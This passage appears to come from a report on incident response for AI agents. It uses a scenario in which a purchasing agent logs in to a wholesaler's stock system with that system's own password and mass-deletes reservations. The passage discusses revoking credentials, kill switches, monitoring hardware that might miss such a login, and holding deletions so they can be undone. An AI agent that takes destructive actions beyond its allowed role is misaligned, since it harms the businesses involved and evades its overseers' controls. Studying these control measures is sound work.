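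Suspending the account would not always be enough. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal framework for agents, would make all of an agent's credentials derive from a single grant of authority. Cancelling the grant would then cancel every credential, including those the agent had passed on to other agents, whether or not the agent cooperated. This would solve many problems but not the wholesaler's, because the instance used a password that belonged to the wholesaler's system and did not derive from the agent's authority. Only the wholesaler could cancel that password, so the desk would have to call back and tell the wholesaler to change it.

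The agent could also start again. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes between revoking an agent's access, which ends its current session, and permanently removing its identity and all its permissions. If access is only revoked, the agent's registration can survive and remain a dormant threat. A short suspension should probably only revoke access, since the furniture maker may be innocent and want its agent back on Wednesday. The software firm can remove the identity later if the investigation confirms the fault.

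Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can shut off AI, because strong systems run across many computers, and that companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the chip company NVIDIA says its monitoring hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. No official could act that quickly. But the purchasing agent was supposed to visit suppliers' websites, so the hardware might not have treated logging in to one with a valid password as leaving the boundary.

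A different approach is to make the damage reversible. Chan and colleagues discuss systems that could void or undo an agent's actions, such as mistaken payments. If the wholesaler's stock system had held every mass deletion for 24 hours before making it final, the staff could have restored the reservations at 07:30 and lost one morning's work. Nobody would need to identify the agent, and the delay would protect just as well against a careless employee.

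It would also work against an agent that runs on somebody's own computer, where no AI company hosts the model and there is no account to suspend. Chan and colleagues leave the question of who should respond to incidents with such agents to further research.
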